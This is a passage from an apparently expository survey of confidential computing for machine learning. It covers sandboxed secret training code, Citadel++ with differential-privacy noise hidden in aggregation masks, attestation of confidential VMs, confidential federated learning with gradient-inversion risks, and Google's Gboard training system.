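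Running time is harder to control. If the sandbox releases each answer after one of eight preset delays, the choice of delay can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request. When each request concerns one patient, a single bit is enough to reveal whether that patient has a particular disease. A single fixed delay would convey nothing, but every request would then take as long as the slowest one. Hunt and colleagues left this fixed-delay version to future work.

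In Chiron, the provider's secret code can leak customer data through the number of training rounds it runs, or through the timing of a message that the enclaves use to arrive at a common model. Hunt and colleagues estimate that such channels could leak dozens of bits. This is very little compared with a whole dataset, but the provider can write the code to leak the most valuable bits. Rounding up the training time would reduce the leak, but the prototype doesn't do this.

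Memory access is probably the most serious open channel. The host can observe which blocks of memory an enclave uses, and the hidden code can choose those blocks to encode a message. Oblivious algorithms don't solve this, because the hospital can't verify that code it has never seen is oblivious. Both papers leave the problem to the chip makers. Until hardware closes this channel, the limits on running time do little against a company that controls both the code and the machine.

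Later work has moved the sandbox to newer hardware. Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues point out in *Erebor* that confidential virtual machines also need a sandbox, because the software inside may deliberately disclose a client's data. *Erebor* adds 4.5–13.2% to running times in tests that include language-model inference. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) object in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that Ryoan handles only one user's data at a time. Their design gives each party's code a separate sandbox and includes the permitted data flows in the attestation, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Programs with irregular memory access take about twice as long. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with covert channels by putting the sandbox on a separate network device, which sends out only encrypted traffic in a regular pattern. The untrusted code therefore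 shares no processor with the sandbox that controls it. Lee, Drean and colleagues report marginal overhead and have used the system to fine-tune language models.

### Perun and the choice between protection and speed

A real service may involve more parties than one customer and one provider. One organisation may own the training data, another the training code and a third the trained model. A fourth may run the service that answers queries, with its clients supplying the inputs. *Perun* (Ozga, Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) coordinates these parties through a policy manager, a key-management service that runs inside an SGX enclave.

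Each party attests the policy manager and gives it a signed policy. The hospital's policy might allow only the company's training program, identified by its hash, to decrypt the records. The company's policy could allow only a particular query service to open the finished model. The policy manager creates the encryption keys and releases them to programs that pass attestation, so no person sees the keys. Only the party that signed a policy can change it.

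This determines who may use which data, but not what the secret code does with them. Perun relies on the parties either to inspect one another's code under a non-disclosure agreement or to run it in a sandbox, which Perun does not supply. An agreement may be enough between two established firms, but if the inspector misses something or breaks the agreement, the injured party has to go to court.

Perun's main experiment was about GPUs, which TEEs did not yet support. The parties can keep all computation inside SGX, or they can send the records out of the enclave to an ordinary GPU. If they use the GPU, a security chip called a trusted platform module records which operating system the machine has started. The policy manager releases keys only if the parties have approved that system and it runs only software with a valid digital signature. This prevents even an attacker with administrator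 rights from starting a program that reads the records on their way to the GPU.

Ozga and colleagues trained a network with 7.8 million weights on 6.1 gigabytes of brain tumour scans and timed one pass over the data.

| Set-up | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, no protection | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Ordinary GPU, no protection | 9 minutes 54 seconds |
| Perun inside SGX | 257 hours 28 minutes |
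| Perun with a GPU | 9 minutes 55 seconds |

The GPU option was about 1,560 times faster than SGX. Running outside the enclave, whose 128 megabytes of protected memory were much too small for this job, accounted for a factor of 47, and the GPU accounted for the remaining factor of 33. The times come from a single run, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Checking the operating system added only 0.7 seconds at the start.

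In return, the parties have to trust the entire operating system, the GPU and its driver. They also have to trust everyone with physical access to the machine, because Perun assumes that attackers have none. This assumption is reasonable in a well-guarded data centre owned by a neutral party, but it is a poor fit for the hospital in this section, which distrusts the company that owns the machines.

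Confidential GPUs have since greatly reduced this trade-off, so Perun's faster option now mainly interests organisations with older GPUs and a host they trust.

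## Citadel++: training with data, code and model all kept secret

The drug company from the first section needs a system that can safely return the improved model to the company that wrote the secret training code, which Chiron cannot do. The drug company may also want to train on the records of several hospitals at once.

*Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) solved part of this problem by splitting the training code in two. The data-handling code reads the records and computes gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, giving the change that would reduce the model's error. The model-updating code adds up the hospitals' gradients and adjusts the weights. Each hospital has its own SGX enclave for the data-handling code, and the company's updating code runs in another. A gradient can reveal the records behind it, so each hospital's enclave adds a random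 mask before sending it. The masks add up to zero, so the company's enclave gets the correct total without seeing any single hospital's gradient. The company can keep the updating code secret because that code never touches a record. The hospitals still have to inspect the data-handling code, but it contains only placeholders for the secret weights and settings.

With up to 32 hospital enclaves, Citadel ran 9–73% slower than the same software outside SGX. The design assumed that everyone would follow the rules, and it didn't stop the company from testing whether a particular patient was in the data. Zhang and colleagues also conceded that a company could design its model to retain records. They suggested having a neutral authority examine the model, or sending the finished model straight to another enclave. The drug company would have to give up either the secrecy of its model or access to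 the finished version.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, Citadel++, that can also keep the data-handling code secret. The team, from Nokia Bell Labs, HKUST in Hong Kong and KAUST in Saudi Arabia, revised the design in 2025.

Citadel++ has four actors: the data owners, the model owner, the service operator and the host. None of them trusts the others, and any may collude. Two hospitals might give the company their records to help it learn about a third hospital. The company might write code that steals data, the operator might put a backdoor into its own service, and the host might tamper with the machines. Chen and colleagues do assume that the TEE hardware works as promised and that the operator and the host keep the service running. They also assume that the hospitals supply the data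 they agreed to, so the design does little about poisoned data.

### One training session

Suppose three hospitals join a session with the drug company. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. The company does the same with its model and both halves of its code. All four then attest the key service, a program that runs in its own TEE, and give it their keys. The operator publishes the source code of all its software, including the key service, so the participants know which measurements to expect.

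The operator then starts five confidential virtual machines. Three handle the hospitals' data and one updates the model. The fifth, the admin component, coordinates the others and keeps a record of which datasets, code and privacy limits the participants have agreed on. Each of the other four registers with the admin component, downloads the encrypted files it needs and requests the keys from the key service. The key service attests the machine, checks that the request matches the agreed session, and releases the keys.

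The key service then discards its own copies of the keys, because the privacy limit covers only one session. If the company could run a second session on the same records, it would get a second model with fresh noise, and the two models together would reveal more than either alone. In the worst case, the ε values of the sessions add up, according to *SoK*, a review of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026). Two sessions at ε = 3 would amount to ε = 6, and one patient's record could make a particular outcome about 400 times as likely, compared with 20 times after a single session. Without the keys, the company has to ask the hospitals again before it can run another session, and each of them can refuse.

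Training then proceeds in steps:

1. The admin component sends a fresh mask to each of the three data-handling machines.
2. Each machine gives the company's data-handling code the current model and a batch of records, and the code returns gradients.
3. The operator's public code on the same machine limits the size of the gradients, adds the mask, and sends the encrypted result to the model-updating machine.
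4. That machine adds up the three results, and the company's updating code changes the weights. The code can also test the new model on a secret test set and ask to stop.
5. The admin component calculates how much of the privacy budget, the total leakage the hospitals have agreed to, the session has used. It ends the session once nothing is left, even if the model is still improving.

### Noise that nobody can subtract

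Citadel++ builds on differentially private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, which is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. It computes a separate gradient g for every record and multiplies it by

min(1, C / ‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is a clipping limit. With C = 2, for example, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 1.5 stays as it is. No record can then contribute more than C to the total. DP-SGD adds random noise to the total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, before it updates the weights. A larger σ means more privacy and usually less accuracy.

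The guarantee is slightly looser than the one defined in the first section because it adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula. Capano and colleagues describe δ as the probability that the ε limit fails. Designers typically set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

When several parties train a model together, whoever generates the noise must not be able to remove it. A hospital that generated the noise alone could tell the company what to subtract. In most of the systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed, every participant adds a small share of the noise, which takes little computation. But colluding participants can subtract their own shares, and the remaining noise may be too weak to protect the others. The parties could also generate the noise jointly with secure multi-party computation, so that nobody knows it. None of the reviewed systems did this for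 noise on gradients, probably because it is slow.

In Citadel++, the admin component generates all the noise inside its TEE and hides it in the masks. For n data owners, it chooses random masks m₁ to mₙ such that

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ = ξ, where ξ ~ N(0, σ²C²I).

The masks add up to the noise ξ instead of zero, and each entry of ξ is an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The model-updating machine receives gᵢ + mᵢ from each data owner i, so the total is the sum of the true gradients plus ξ. DP-SGD would produce the same total if one trusted party held all the data.

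The following numbers show this for a single weight in the model.

| Hospital | True gradient | Mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| Third | 4 | −2.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The company's code can read 12, −8 and 1.3, which look random. It can also read their total of 5.3, which is the true total of 5 plus noise of 0.3.

If the first two hospitals collude with the company and give it their records, the company can recompute their gradients, 2 and −1, and subtract them from 5.3. This leaves 4.3 for the third hospital, whose true gradient is 4, so the full noise of 0.3 still protects it. The company can also work out the first two masks, since 12 − 2 = 10 and −8 + 1 = −7, but it can't find the third without knowing the total of all three, which is the secret noise.

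The original Citadel does not prevent this collusion. Its masks add up to zero, so the third mask would be −3 and the third hospital would send 1. The colluders could work out the mask and subtract it to recover the hospital's exact value, 4. Zhang and colleagues argued that such collusion would require extra code in the enclaves, which the honest hospitals would notice on inspection. But the company can do the subtraction in its own secret updating code, which the hospitals never inspect. Chen and colleagues list Citadel as unprotected against this kind of collusion.

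Differential privacy also limits what the company can learn from the finished model. Further processing of the noisy totals can't weaken this guarantee, no matter what the updating code does. Citadel++ can therefore let the company keep both its updating code and the improved weights.

However, the noise hides individual patients, not hospitals. In the example, 4.3 is a fairly good estimate of 4, and over many steps the colluders could learn a lot about the third hospital's patients as a group. They might learn, for instance, that it treats an unusual number of people with a rare disease. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, point out that guarantees for single records don't hide whether an institution took part or what it is researching. Extending the guarantee to a whole institution doesn't work well, because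 an institution may contribute millions of related records and the resulting limit would be too weak to be useful.

### Adjusting the clipping limit and the noise

DP-SGD works well only with a suitable clipping limit, C. Too small a limit removes much of the information in the gradients, while too large a limit adds more noise than the gradients can tolerate, because the noise grows with C. The best value changes as the model learns, and in Citadel++ nobody is allowed to look at the gradients to choose it.

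Citadel++ therefore sets C automatically. Each data-handling machine counts how many of its gradients fall into each of several length ranges and sends the counts to the admin component. The admin component sums the counts from all the hospitals, adds noise to the totals, and picks the length that would leave a chosen share of the gradients unclipped. Changing one patient's record can move one gradient to a different range, which changes two counts by one each, so moderate noise is enough to hide the change. The noisy counts still use some of the privacy budget.

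This adjustment takes very little time, but someone must still choose the share of gradients to leave unclipped. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained with a target of 75% or more failed to converge because the clipping limit, and with it the noise, became too large.

Under a fixed privacy budget, longer training also requires more noise in each step. In the simplest case, when every step uses all the records, the privacy guarantee depends only on σ/√T, where T is the number of steps. Training for four times as many steps therefore requires twice as much noise in each step.

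The design also includes a noise correction, which adds extra noise in one step and removes part of it in the next. If the admin component generates noise ξₜ in step t, it adds

ξₜ₊₁ − λξₜ

in the following step, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7 and noise of 10 in the first step, the second step removes 7, so only 3 stays in the model. Because most of the noise disappears again, the admin component can make it 1/(1 − λ), or about 3.3, times as large to begin with. The finished model ends up with roughly the same amount of noise as under ordinary DP-SGD.

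This helps against an attacker who sees the gradients from only one or a few steps, since those contain much more noise. An attacker who records every step can account for the correction, and Chen and colleagues prove only the ordinary guarantee for that case. The company's updating code receives the total at every step, so the correction adds little protection against the company. In tests on handwritten digits, the correction left accuracy about the same at λ = 0.7 and lowered it slightly at λ = 0.9, probably because each gradient comes from a temporarily noisier model and fits the corrected model less well.

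### Confining the hidden code

The masks protect only the data they are applied to, so Citadel++ also confines the company's data-handling code in a sandbox. Ryoan and Chiron also use sandboxes, but Citadel++ builds its sandbox from ordinary Linux features.

The operator's public code runs in each confidential virtual machine with full administrator rights. It starts the company's code as a separate process without those rights and limits what that process can access using Linux namespaces, the feature that gives containers on the same machine separate files and networks. The company's process can open a network connection only to the operator's code, which clips and masks whatever it receives. The company's process cannot reach other processes through shared memory or message queues.

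At every training step, the operator's code starts a new process with a clean file system and gives it only the records for that step. The company's code therefore can't collect records over many steps and release them later. Starting a process and loading the model code takes time, so Citadel++ keeps several processes ready, each with a dummy model already loaded.

This kind of sandbox needs a confidential virtual machine because, in an SGX enclave, code loaded later runs in the same memory and with the same rights as the code meant to control it. Ryoan solved this by restricting the machine code of the hidden program, so the company had to recompile its software. With Citadel++, the company can use ordinary Python code and a confidential GPU.

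The drawback is that the hospitals have to trust the Linux kernel to keep the company's code inside the sandbox. Thijsman and colleagues compare their own design with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms and call containers a weaker boundary than their WebAssembly sandboxes. The same criticism probably applies to Citadel++, since a single flaw in the kernel could let the hidden code escape.

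The privacy calculation assumes that each record affects only its own gradient, but the sandbox may not enforce this. It starts a new process for each step, not for each record, so malicious code could receive 64 records together and write one patient's data into all 64 gradients. Clipping limits each gradient separately, so that patient's effect on the total could be up to 64 times as large as the calculation allows. Running each record in its own process would prevent this but make training much slower.

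Chen and colleagues leave side channels and physical attacks out of scope, so the hidden code can still leak data through its running time, as in Chiron. If it signalled one bit to the host in every training step, it would leak 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest adding data-oblivious algorithms, but the hospitals couldn't verify that the hidden code used them.

### Extending the measurement of a confidential virtual machine

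The hospitals can't inspect the company's code, so they rely entirely on the operator's public code to clip the gradients, add the masks and enforce the sandbox. They need proof that this code is running unaltered, and the standard attestation report of a confidential virtual machine doesn't provide it.

Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels of attestation.

| Level | What the report covers |
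|---|---|
| 1 | The processor and its security hardware |
| 2 | The firmware, which protects the memory and starts the virtual machine |
| 3 | The kernel of the operating system inside the virtual machine |
| 4 | Everything else, including the application |

Today's most basic reports cover mainly the first two levels, and only the state of the machine at launch. With AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, the measurement typically includes just the virtual firmware, which then loads everything else. The operator could start the machine with the right firmware and a kernel that copies the records, or log in after launch and switch off the masks. Neither would change the measurement.

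This is less of a problem for a customer who rents a confidential virtual machine for its own use, because the customer controls what happens inside it. In Citadel++, the operator controls the machine, and the operator is one of the parties the hospitals don't trust.

Citadel++ uses measured boot to detect changes to the kernel. The virtual firmware contains hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's start-up settings, and compares them with the actual files before starting the kernel. If the operator replaces the kernel but not the firmware, the comparison fails. If the operator also changes the hash in the firmware, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the keys.

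A locked policy prevents changes after launch. It removes remote login and the Kubernetes command that opens a command line inside a running container, leaving only a few functions that the components need to communicate. The attestation report includes a hash of the policy, and a program in the initial file system rejects any policy that doesn't match the hash. Participants can therefore use the report to check that the operator cannot log in.

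The application needs its own check because the untrusted host could alter it before it reaches the virtual machine. Citadel++ builds on Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines. In the standard set-up, the host downloads the container image, which contains the application and its files, and passes it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine could download the image itself, but this would take a lot of memory and slow down every start.

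Citadel++ leaves the image on the host and checks it with a Linux feature called dm-verity. When the operator prepares the image, a tool divides it into blocks and hashes each one. It then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains. A change to any block would change the root hash. The locked policy contains the expected root hash, and the virtual machine checks each block against it when reading the block. The attestation report covers the policy and, through the root hash, the application.

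The hospitals still have to confirm that all these hashes match the published source code. Most of the deployments that Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues tested failed at this step.

### Speed, accuracy and the comparison with cryptography

Chen and colleagues tested Citadel++ with four data-handling machines and three models. They trained two small image-recognition networks from scratch and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, to sort news articles into four topics. The table gives the overhead of the sandbox when each data-handling machine processed 64 records per step.

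| Model | Training data | Sandbox overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 44.3% |
| Six-layer network | CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 8.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | AG News, 120,000 news articles | 3.6% |

The sandbox adds overhead by loading the model and passing gradients back. The percentage overhead falls as models grow, because computation takes longer in larger models. It rises with batch size, because there are more gradients to pass back. For the six-layer network, it rose from 8.8% with batches of 64 to 18.0% with batches of 1,024.

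The checks on the kernel and the container image did not slow training down. The set-up with these checks was 2.9–32.0% faster than one based on Kata Containers, a common way to run containers in virtual machines, mainly because it reserved memory in advance and read files more efficiently.

For RoBERTa-base with batches of 128, a confidential GPU (an NVIDIA H100) cut the time for handling data by 93.9% and the time for updating the model by 96.9%, speedups of about 16 and 32 times.

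Chen and colleagues also compared Citadel++ with *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a cryptographic system that needs no trusted hardware. In *Pencil*, the model owner trains with one data owner at a time. The two sides split every intermediate result into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value, and each side keeps one. They use homomorphic encryption for the large multiplications and a two-party protocol for the remaining operations. After each step, the model owner receives the change to the weights, to which the data owner can add noise. The model owner can then continue with another data owner.

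On CPUs, Citadel++ ran a training step 7 to 543 times faster than Pencil. On GPUs it was up to 113 times faster, although Pencil was slightly faster for the smallest network with batches of 64. The comparison covers only the two image networks. Pencil cannot run the attention layers in RoBERTa-base, and it ran out of memory on the six-layer network with batches of 1,024. A difference this large is plausible, since Capano and colleagues found that training on encrypted data can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training.

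The two systems offer different protection, however. Pencil relies on mathematics instead of chip makers, and its protocol protects the data and the weights even if participants collude. But it assumes that all participants follow the protocol, and they all have to know the model's design. The drug company would therefore have to reveal its design, and the hospitals would have to trust the company to follow the protocol. Pencil may be fast enough for small models with a published design. Liu and colleagues trained simple networks on MNIST within five hours. Without noise for differential privacy, one of them reached 97.74% accuracy, compared with 97.82% for ordinary training.

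Noise is the main reason Citadel++ suits some training jobs much better than others. In runs of 1,000 steps, accuracy was generally higher with a larger ε, and all three models reached or approached the accuracy of training without noise. Some were still improving when the budget ran out. Larger models usually lose too much accuracy if they learn from scratch with DP-SGD, so the team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base instead. It used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning would suit the drug company, which already has a model and wants to improve it. A company that wanted to train a large model entirely on the hospitals' records would probably find the loss of accuracy too high. RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, so the tests don't establish how well the design would work for the language models that companies fine-tune today.

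## Federated learning with protected hardware at the server and at the data owners' sites

The TEE designs described so far require data owners to upload encrypted records to a shared machine, which some hospitals and banks may not be allowed to do. Duy and colleagues point out that when a security policy requires data to stay in one place, such as a medical institution, the model has to be sent there, into an environment its owner does not trust.

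Suppose the drug company wants to improve its side-effect model with the records of five hospitals, none of which may let its records leave the premises. With federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only updates to a central server, the aggregator, which merges them. Each hospital is now a host as well as a data owner, and the company's weights are on machines that the company doesn't control.

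The hospitals fear that whoever runs the aggregator will reconstruct patient records from the updates. They also have to run the company's code next to their records. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues add in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (ACM Queue, 2024) that participants must trust the aggregator to admit only trustworthy members, to combine the updates as agreed and to use the model only for agreed purposes.

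The company fears that someone at a hospital will copy the model. It also needs to know that each hospital trains on the promised data, since a hospital could skip the training or send false updates that spoil the model for everyone.

### How an update gives away a record

For some networks, simple division is enough to recover a patient record from an update, even though the update is only a list of changes to the model's weights.

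Take a network whose first layer is fully connected, which means that every neuron receives every input value. A neuron multiplies the patient's values x by its weights w, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If a patient activates the neuron, the gradients for that patient are

gradient for w = c × x and gradient for b = c,

where c measures how strongly the neuron affects the model's error. The server receives both gradients, and dividing the first by the second gives x, the patient's exact values.

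Hospitals normally train on batches, so a neuron's gradients sum the contributions of every patient whose data activated it, and the division gives a meaningless blend. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a way to separate the patients' contributions. The numbers here illustrate the method for two patients, A and B.

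| Neuron | Activated by | Gradient for age | Gradient for blood pressure | Gradient for bias | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1.20 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 60 and 140 |
| Second | A and B | 1.95 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 48.75 and 125 |
| Second, after subtracting A | B | 1.35 | 3.60 | 0.03 | 45 and 120 |

From the first neuron, the server learns that patient A is 60 and has a blood pressure of 140. It can then use its own copy of the model to calculate what A contributed to the second neuron and subtract it, which exposes patient B. Each recovered patient can expose others in the same way. To tell real patients from blends, the server runs each candidate through the model and checks whether the resulting gradient matches the one it received. This check also reveals the patient's label, such as whether the side effect occurred.

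In tests with 1,000 first-layer neurons, a passive server that followed the protocol recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and all of a batch of 64 tabular records. A server that altered the biases before sending out the model recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets. The tests used a small two-layer network, with freshly randomised weights in the passive case, and each client returned the gradient of a single training step. Hospitals often train for many steps before they return anything, which the attack doesn't cover.

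The evidence for modern image models is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested a different attack, which starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the one the server received. They judged reconstruction unlikely for modern classifiers and object detectors if the server is honest but curious, even when an update comes from a single image. They leave open whether the result applies to other kinds of data, and they exclude servers that tamper with the model or already know what typical client data look like. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company.

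The uncertainty has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that such an attack could expose, and the project went no further. The project used tabular data, so evidence that image models resist the attack would not have resolved the regulator's concern.

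### A TEE at each end

Confidential federated learning puts both the aggregator and the training at each site inside TEEs. The two kinds of TEE meet different demands.

| | TEE at the aggregator | TEE at each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps secret | Each hospital's updates, from the company | The weights, and the training code if it is secret, from the hospital's administrators |
| Proves | The server combined the updates as agreed | The hospital ran the agreed preparation and training steps |
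| Leaves open | What the finished model reveals about patients | Whether the records are true |

An aggregator TEE is enough if the hospitals only want to keep their updates private and the model is not secret. A drug company that wants to keep its model secret also needs TEEs at the hospitals, because otherwise any administrator there could copy the weights from memory.

Each machine attests the others before it exchanges anything with them. It puts its attestation report in the certificate it shows the others, which accept the connection only if the report meets their own policy. A hospital's machine checks the aggregator before sending an update, and the aggregator checks the hospital's machine before sending the model.

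This is circular, because if every machine's measurement included the measurements it expects from the others, nobody could calculate any of them first. Guo and colleagues suggest including the aggregator's policy in its attestation and leaving the hospitals' policies out of theirs. The hospitals can then see what kinds of participants the aggregator will admit before they trust it.

Their prototype ran on confidential virtual machines without GPUs and reduced training throughput by 5% on a simple image-recognition task. They call this an initial result that needs testing on larger workloads.

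### Attestation and code approval in NVIDIA FLARE

The prototype ran on NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used framework for federated learning. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* labels the company's own confidential version a technical preview. Its on-premises form protects a valuable model from the sites that train it. Its form for Microsoft's Azure cloud suits groups that mainly want to protect their updates and are willing to share the training code and the model's design.

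NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes the on-premises form. A project admin builds a disk image for a confidential virtual machine, containing the training software and the company's weights, and sends it to the hospitals. Each hospital's IT administrator attaches a drive with the patient records and starts the image on a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

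Most of the image is encrypted. Right after the kernel starts, a small program contacts a remote key service, which attests the processor and then releases the disk key. Training begins only after a later check that also covers the GPU. Nobody can log in to the running machine, and its firewall blocks all connections except those on a fixed list.

The hospital's machine then registers with the FLARE server, and each verifies the other's attestation. According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation, all sites repeat these checks on each other at regular intervals, and the whole system shuts down if a protected site fails a check. The checks skip sites without TEEs, so they give the other participants no information about what those sites are running.

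Reviewers have to approve all training code before it goes into the image, and FLARE blocks code that a participant tries to add later. However, the design assumes full trust in the person who builds the image and the computer used to build it. A hospital cannot inspect the encrypted image it receives, and attestation shows only that its machine is running the intended image, not that the image contains the approved code. If the drug company appoints the project admin, the hospitals would need a neutral builder or a way to reproduce the image's measurement themselves.

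They should also settle in advance who gets the result, because only the project admin can download the finished model.

The company has to accept some risks too. The hospital can read the application logs and edit a partition that holds local settings, so the company must ensure that neither exposes the model. The server is also in the hospital's building, and the chip vendors' guarantees exclude physical attacks.

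### Correct training on false records

Attestation can prove which program processed which data, but not that the data are accurate. Suppose one of the five hospitals contributes 10,000 records, and 800 of them are marked "no side effects" only because nobody asked the patient. The hospital runs the approved code on genuine hardware, and every attestation succeeds, but the model still underestimates the medicine's risk. A dishonest hospital could cause the same error by editing the records before training.

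Guo and colleagues limit the problem by making each data owner commit to a dataset in advance. The hospital computes a root hash over its records, as Citadel++ does for container images, and combines it with a random number so that others can't guess the records and confirm the guess by hashing them. The attestation report includes this commitment, and the TEE checks each block of data against it during training.

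The hospital can still commit to false records, but it can't swap them later in response to what the model has learned. An attacker therefore has to prepare false data that will work whatever the other hospitals contribute. If the model turns out to be faulty, auditors can identify the datasets used to train it. The checks slowed sequential reading from disk by up to 40%, but this had little effect on training time because computation is the main limit on training speed.

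#### Filtering suspicious updates

The aggregator can also limit the influence of any one hospital, for example by taking the median of the updates instead of the average. If five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 for one weight, the average is −3.16, which would ruin the weight, but the median is 1.0. If the last hospital had honestly proposed 1.3, the median would have been 1.1, so the attack shifts the median by only 0.1.

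Such filters need each hospital's update separately, so they don't work with the masked gradients in Citadel++, where the company's updating code can read only the total. An aggregator TEE avoids this problem because attested code can compare individual updates without revealing them to anyone.

Filters miss false data that produce ordinary-looking updates, such as the 800 incomplete records. They may also reject updates from a specialist hospital whose patients really are different, and whose records the company could need most. Deliberate poisoning may be less dangerous than early research suggested. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and others, which found that several attacks considered strong had much less effect under realistic conditions.

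#### Proof of each training step

An attestation report from the start of a job doesn't show what happened afterwards. Guo, Paverd and colleagues wrote that the integrity of TEEs holds even when side channels leak data, but they describe an exception in *ExclaveFL* (2024). If a hospital uses a side channel to extract the key for its attested connection, it can send any update, and the aggregator will accept it as coming from the approved code.

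ExclaveFL produces a signed record of every step, with hashes of the step's input, code and output. An auditor links these records into a graph that runs from the original datasets to the finished model. If a hospital skipped the step that removes personal information, or the aggregator left out one hospital's update, the auditor would see it in the graph.

The hardware keeps the signing key away from all software, so the proofs stay valid even if the host reads everything in the machine's memory. The full design needs small changes to the chip makers' firmware. Guo and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version on existing AMD processors, and it reduced training throughput by less than 12%. The proofs do not keep the weights secret, so the drug company would still need a TEE for that.

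### Google's system for phone keyboards

Google has used federated learning for years to train the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. Each phone holds its user's typing data, computes an update and sends it to Google, which is the model owner, the service operator and the host. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confidential Federated Computations* that adding differential privacy to a basic system of this kind meant either putting excessive noise into every phone's update or assuming that the server was honest.

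*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which moves the training to Google's servers. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of updates. This is still federated learning under a definition that Google's researchers proposed in 2024, which emphasises the data owner's control over the data rather than where the computation takes place. The new system would not help a hospital whose records may not leave the building in any form.

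#### From upload to finished model

Before a phone uploads anything, it obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in TEEs, along with an access policy. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. The phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them, and then encrypts its data under the policy.

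The phone can then disconnect. When Google starts a training job, the key service attests the servers and releases the decryption keys only to those running the software named in the policy. One TEE runs the program, attests other TEEs, and distributes work to them. The program adds noise before it releases a model, so Google sees only protected results.

The program can also load a processing step that Google keeps secret. The public program applies this step to each user's data separately, so one user's data can't spread into another's contribution. Citadel++ lacks this separation within a batch. The secret step could still leak data through side channels.

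Like MammothDP, Google's system has to stop the host from using a crash to repeat steps and average out the noise. The key service therefore records each job's progress. In the paper's example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would release the round 200 model again.

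#### Results from Gboard

Phones used to take part only while they were charging, on Wi-Fi and free to finish the job. In the new system they only have to prepare an upload, so interruptions matter much less. The program also has all the data before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Hiding a phone's contributions takes less noise when they appear in fewer rounds, further apart.

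| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones whose data Google used | 8.5 million, over 38 days of training | 17.8 million, collected in about six days before training |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: most rounds with the same phone | 8 | 3 |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: fewest rounds between its appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model after 5,000 rounds: noise level for the same privacy budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |
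| English model in the live test: privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in the live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The live test compared models on groups of 3.5 million phones each. The new model performed about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. Its advantage was a privacy budget three times smaller.

The budget is in units of zCDP, a variant of differential privacy that suits long training runs. A budget of ρ guarantees ordinary differential privacy with

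ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the old budget corresponds to an ε of about 8.3 and the new one to about 4.7. The improvement looks smaller on this more familiar scale.

These results don't isolate the overhead of the TEEs, because the old system trained on phones and the new one trains on servers. The models are also small, with at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the machines.

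#### Fake users and side channels

Google's system cannot verify that an upload contains what a user typed. Differential privacy limits the influence of each upload, but someone who controls many fake phones can still distort the model.

Fake users also make it easier to spy on real ones. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) apply the same platform to usage statistics. They state that the platform does not prevent fake inputs or side-channel leaks, and assume that the chip maker does not collude with Google.

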